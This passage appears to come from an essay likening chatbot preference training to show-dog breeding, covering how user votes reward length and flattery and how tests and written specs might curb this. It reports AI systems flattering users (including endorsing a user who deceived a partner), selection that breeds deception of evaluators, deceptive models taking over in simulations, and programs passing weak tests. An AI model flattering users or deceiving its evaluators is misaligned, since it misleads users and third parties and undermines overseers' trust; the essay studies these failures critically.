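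In preference judging, the person who chooses an answer is often affected by it, so users might restrain exaggeration better than show judges do. This should be easiest with length, because users can notice at once that an answer takes too long to read. The harm from a confident mistake or bad personal advice may appear much later, and the user may never connect it with the chatbot.

Users don't seem to do much to limit even length, since those in Scale AI's comparisons usually chose much longer answers over shorter ones. A voter can pick an answer because it looks thorough without reading all of it, so choosing a long answer may take very little extra effort.

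Flattery may also harm someone outside the conversation. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* repeats an example from Cheng and colleagues' research in which a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The chatbot said the user's actions seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The girlfriend had no say in how that answer was rated. Cheng and colleagues also found that flattered people apologized less, which suggests a similar harm to others.

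Developers pay for the extra computing power that longer answers take, so they have a reason to shorten them. A compliment adds almost nothing to that cost and may bring the user back. This suggests that companies would correct length sooner than flattery, but their recent models don't clearly follow that pattern. In Findeis and colleagues' comparisons, Google's models stopped praising users' questions but remained wordier than GPT-4o.

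### How much the judge sees

A show judge may have two minutes to choose between dogs and doesn't have to live with one that snores. A voter on Arena may be a real user with a real question, but can vote after a single exchange, before finding out whether a tone that is pleasant once becomes tiresome in every answer. LMArena told its users that companies learn from these votes which phrasing sounds more helpful and "what tone feels more human".

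Suppose a chatbot's first compliment to a user is worth 0.28 on the Bradley–Terry scale, as in the earlier example, and each further compliment is worth 0.1 less than the one before. The fourth is then worth −0.02, and the average over ten exchanges, with one compliment in each, is −0.17. If developers collect votes only on the first exchange, the answer with a compliment wins 57% of the time, and training adds compliments. If votes reflected the average over all ten exchanges, that answer would win 46% of the time, and training would remove compliments.

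The numbers are invented, but the example suggests a useful experiment. Researchers could give people the same chatbot for several weeks, with and without compliments, and compare their preferences at the beginning and end. They could do the same for length and confidence.

Moving the judgment closer to everyday use isn't enough. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings behind the GPT-4o update came from people using ChatGPT for their own purposes. In a statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI said these ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a user who gets bad advice in a pleasant tone may not know the advice is bad, just as many owners of flat-faced dogs don't recognize noisy breathing as a problem.

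Harris models the problem mathematically for AI systems that design their successors while humans decide which ones get resources. If deceiving the human evaluators makes a system more successful than its ability alone would, selection increases both ability and deception. The model is about possible future systems, but raters can have the same trouble today when a better answer also has mistakes that are harder to spot.

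Breeders sometimes wait for results instead of judging by appearance. Dairy breeders, for example, have long judged bulls by their daughters' milk records. A developer could similarly ask users a week later whether an answer had worked. Their reports would be slower to collect and harder to interpret than votes, since advice can fail for reasons unrelated to its quality.

### Tests of work and written principles

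Some dogs have to do a job. A Border Collie that can't control sheep will fail a herding trial even if it would win at a show. If breeders mate only dogs that pass, we would expect the breed to stay physically able to run and breathe. Comparing working and show lines of the same breed would test this well, provided researchers accounted for differences in ancestry.

Mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers serve a similar purpose for language models. A flattering proof that contains a mistake should get no reward. But judges' preferences don't always work against correctness. Lambert writes that preference training alone also improves mathematics and coding.

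A herding trial tests much of the dog at once, because the dog uses the same lungs in the field and in the show ring. A model's habits can differ greatly between tasks, as GPT-5.2's needless length did, so testing a model's code may do little to curb its flattery in personal advice. But habits can also spread between settings, as mentions of goblins did beyond the Nerdy personality, so good habits might spread from checkable tasks too.

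A check can also be too easy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing only their two easiest tests, people accepted more of the incorrect programs. In the simulations described in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, no single measure kept deceptive models from taking over without a large loss of performance. The researchers succeeded when they both improved the evaluators and adapted the tests as the models changed.

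Developers also write down how they want models to behave. OpenAI's public Model Spec does this for its models and serves a similar purpose to a breed standard. The October 2026 version is organized around five values, including honesty, harm minimization and care. From breeding, we would expect such a document to do little to limit a trait if its wording allows more of that trait, as the word "short" did for muzzles. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with faulty rubrics fits this expectation, since a judge told to reward supportiveness made a small model slightly more sycophantic.

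The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec specifically told models not to be sycophantic, but the company released the flattering GPT-4o update two months later. Its release checks didn't include a specific test for sycophancy, so they couldn't measure whether the model followed that instruction.
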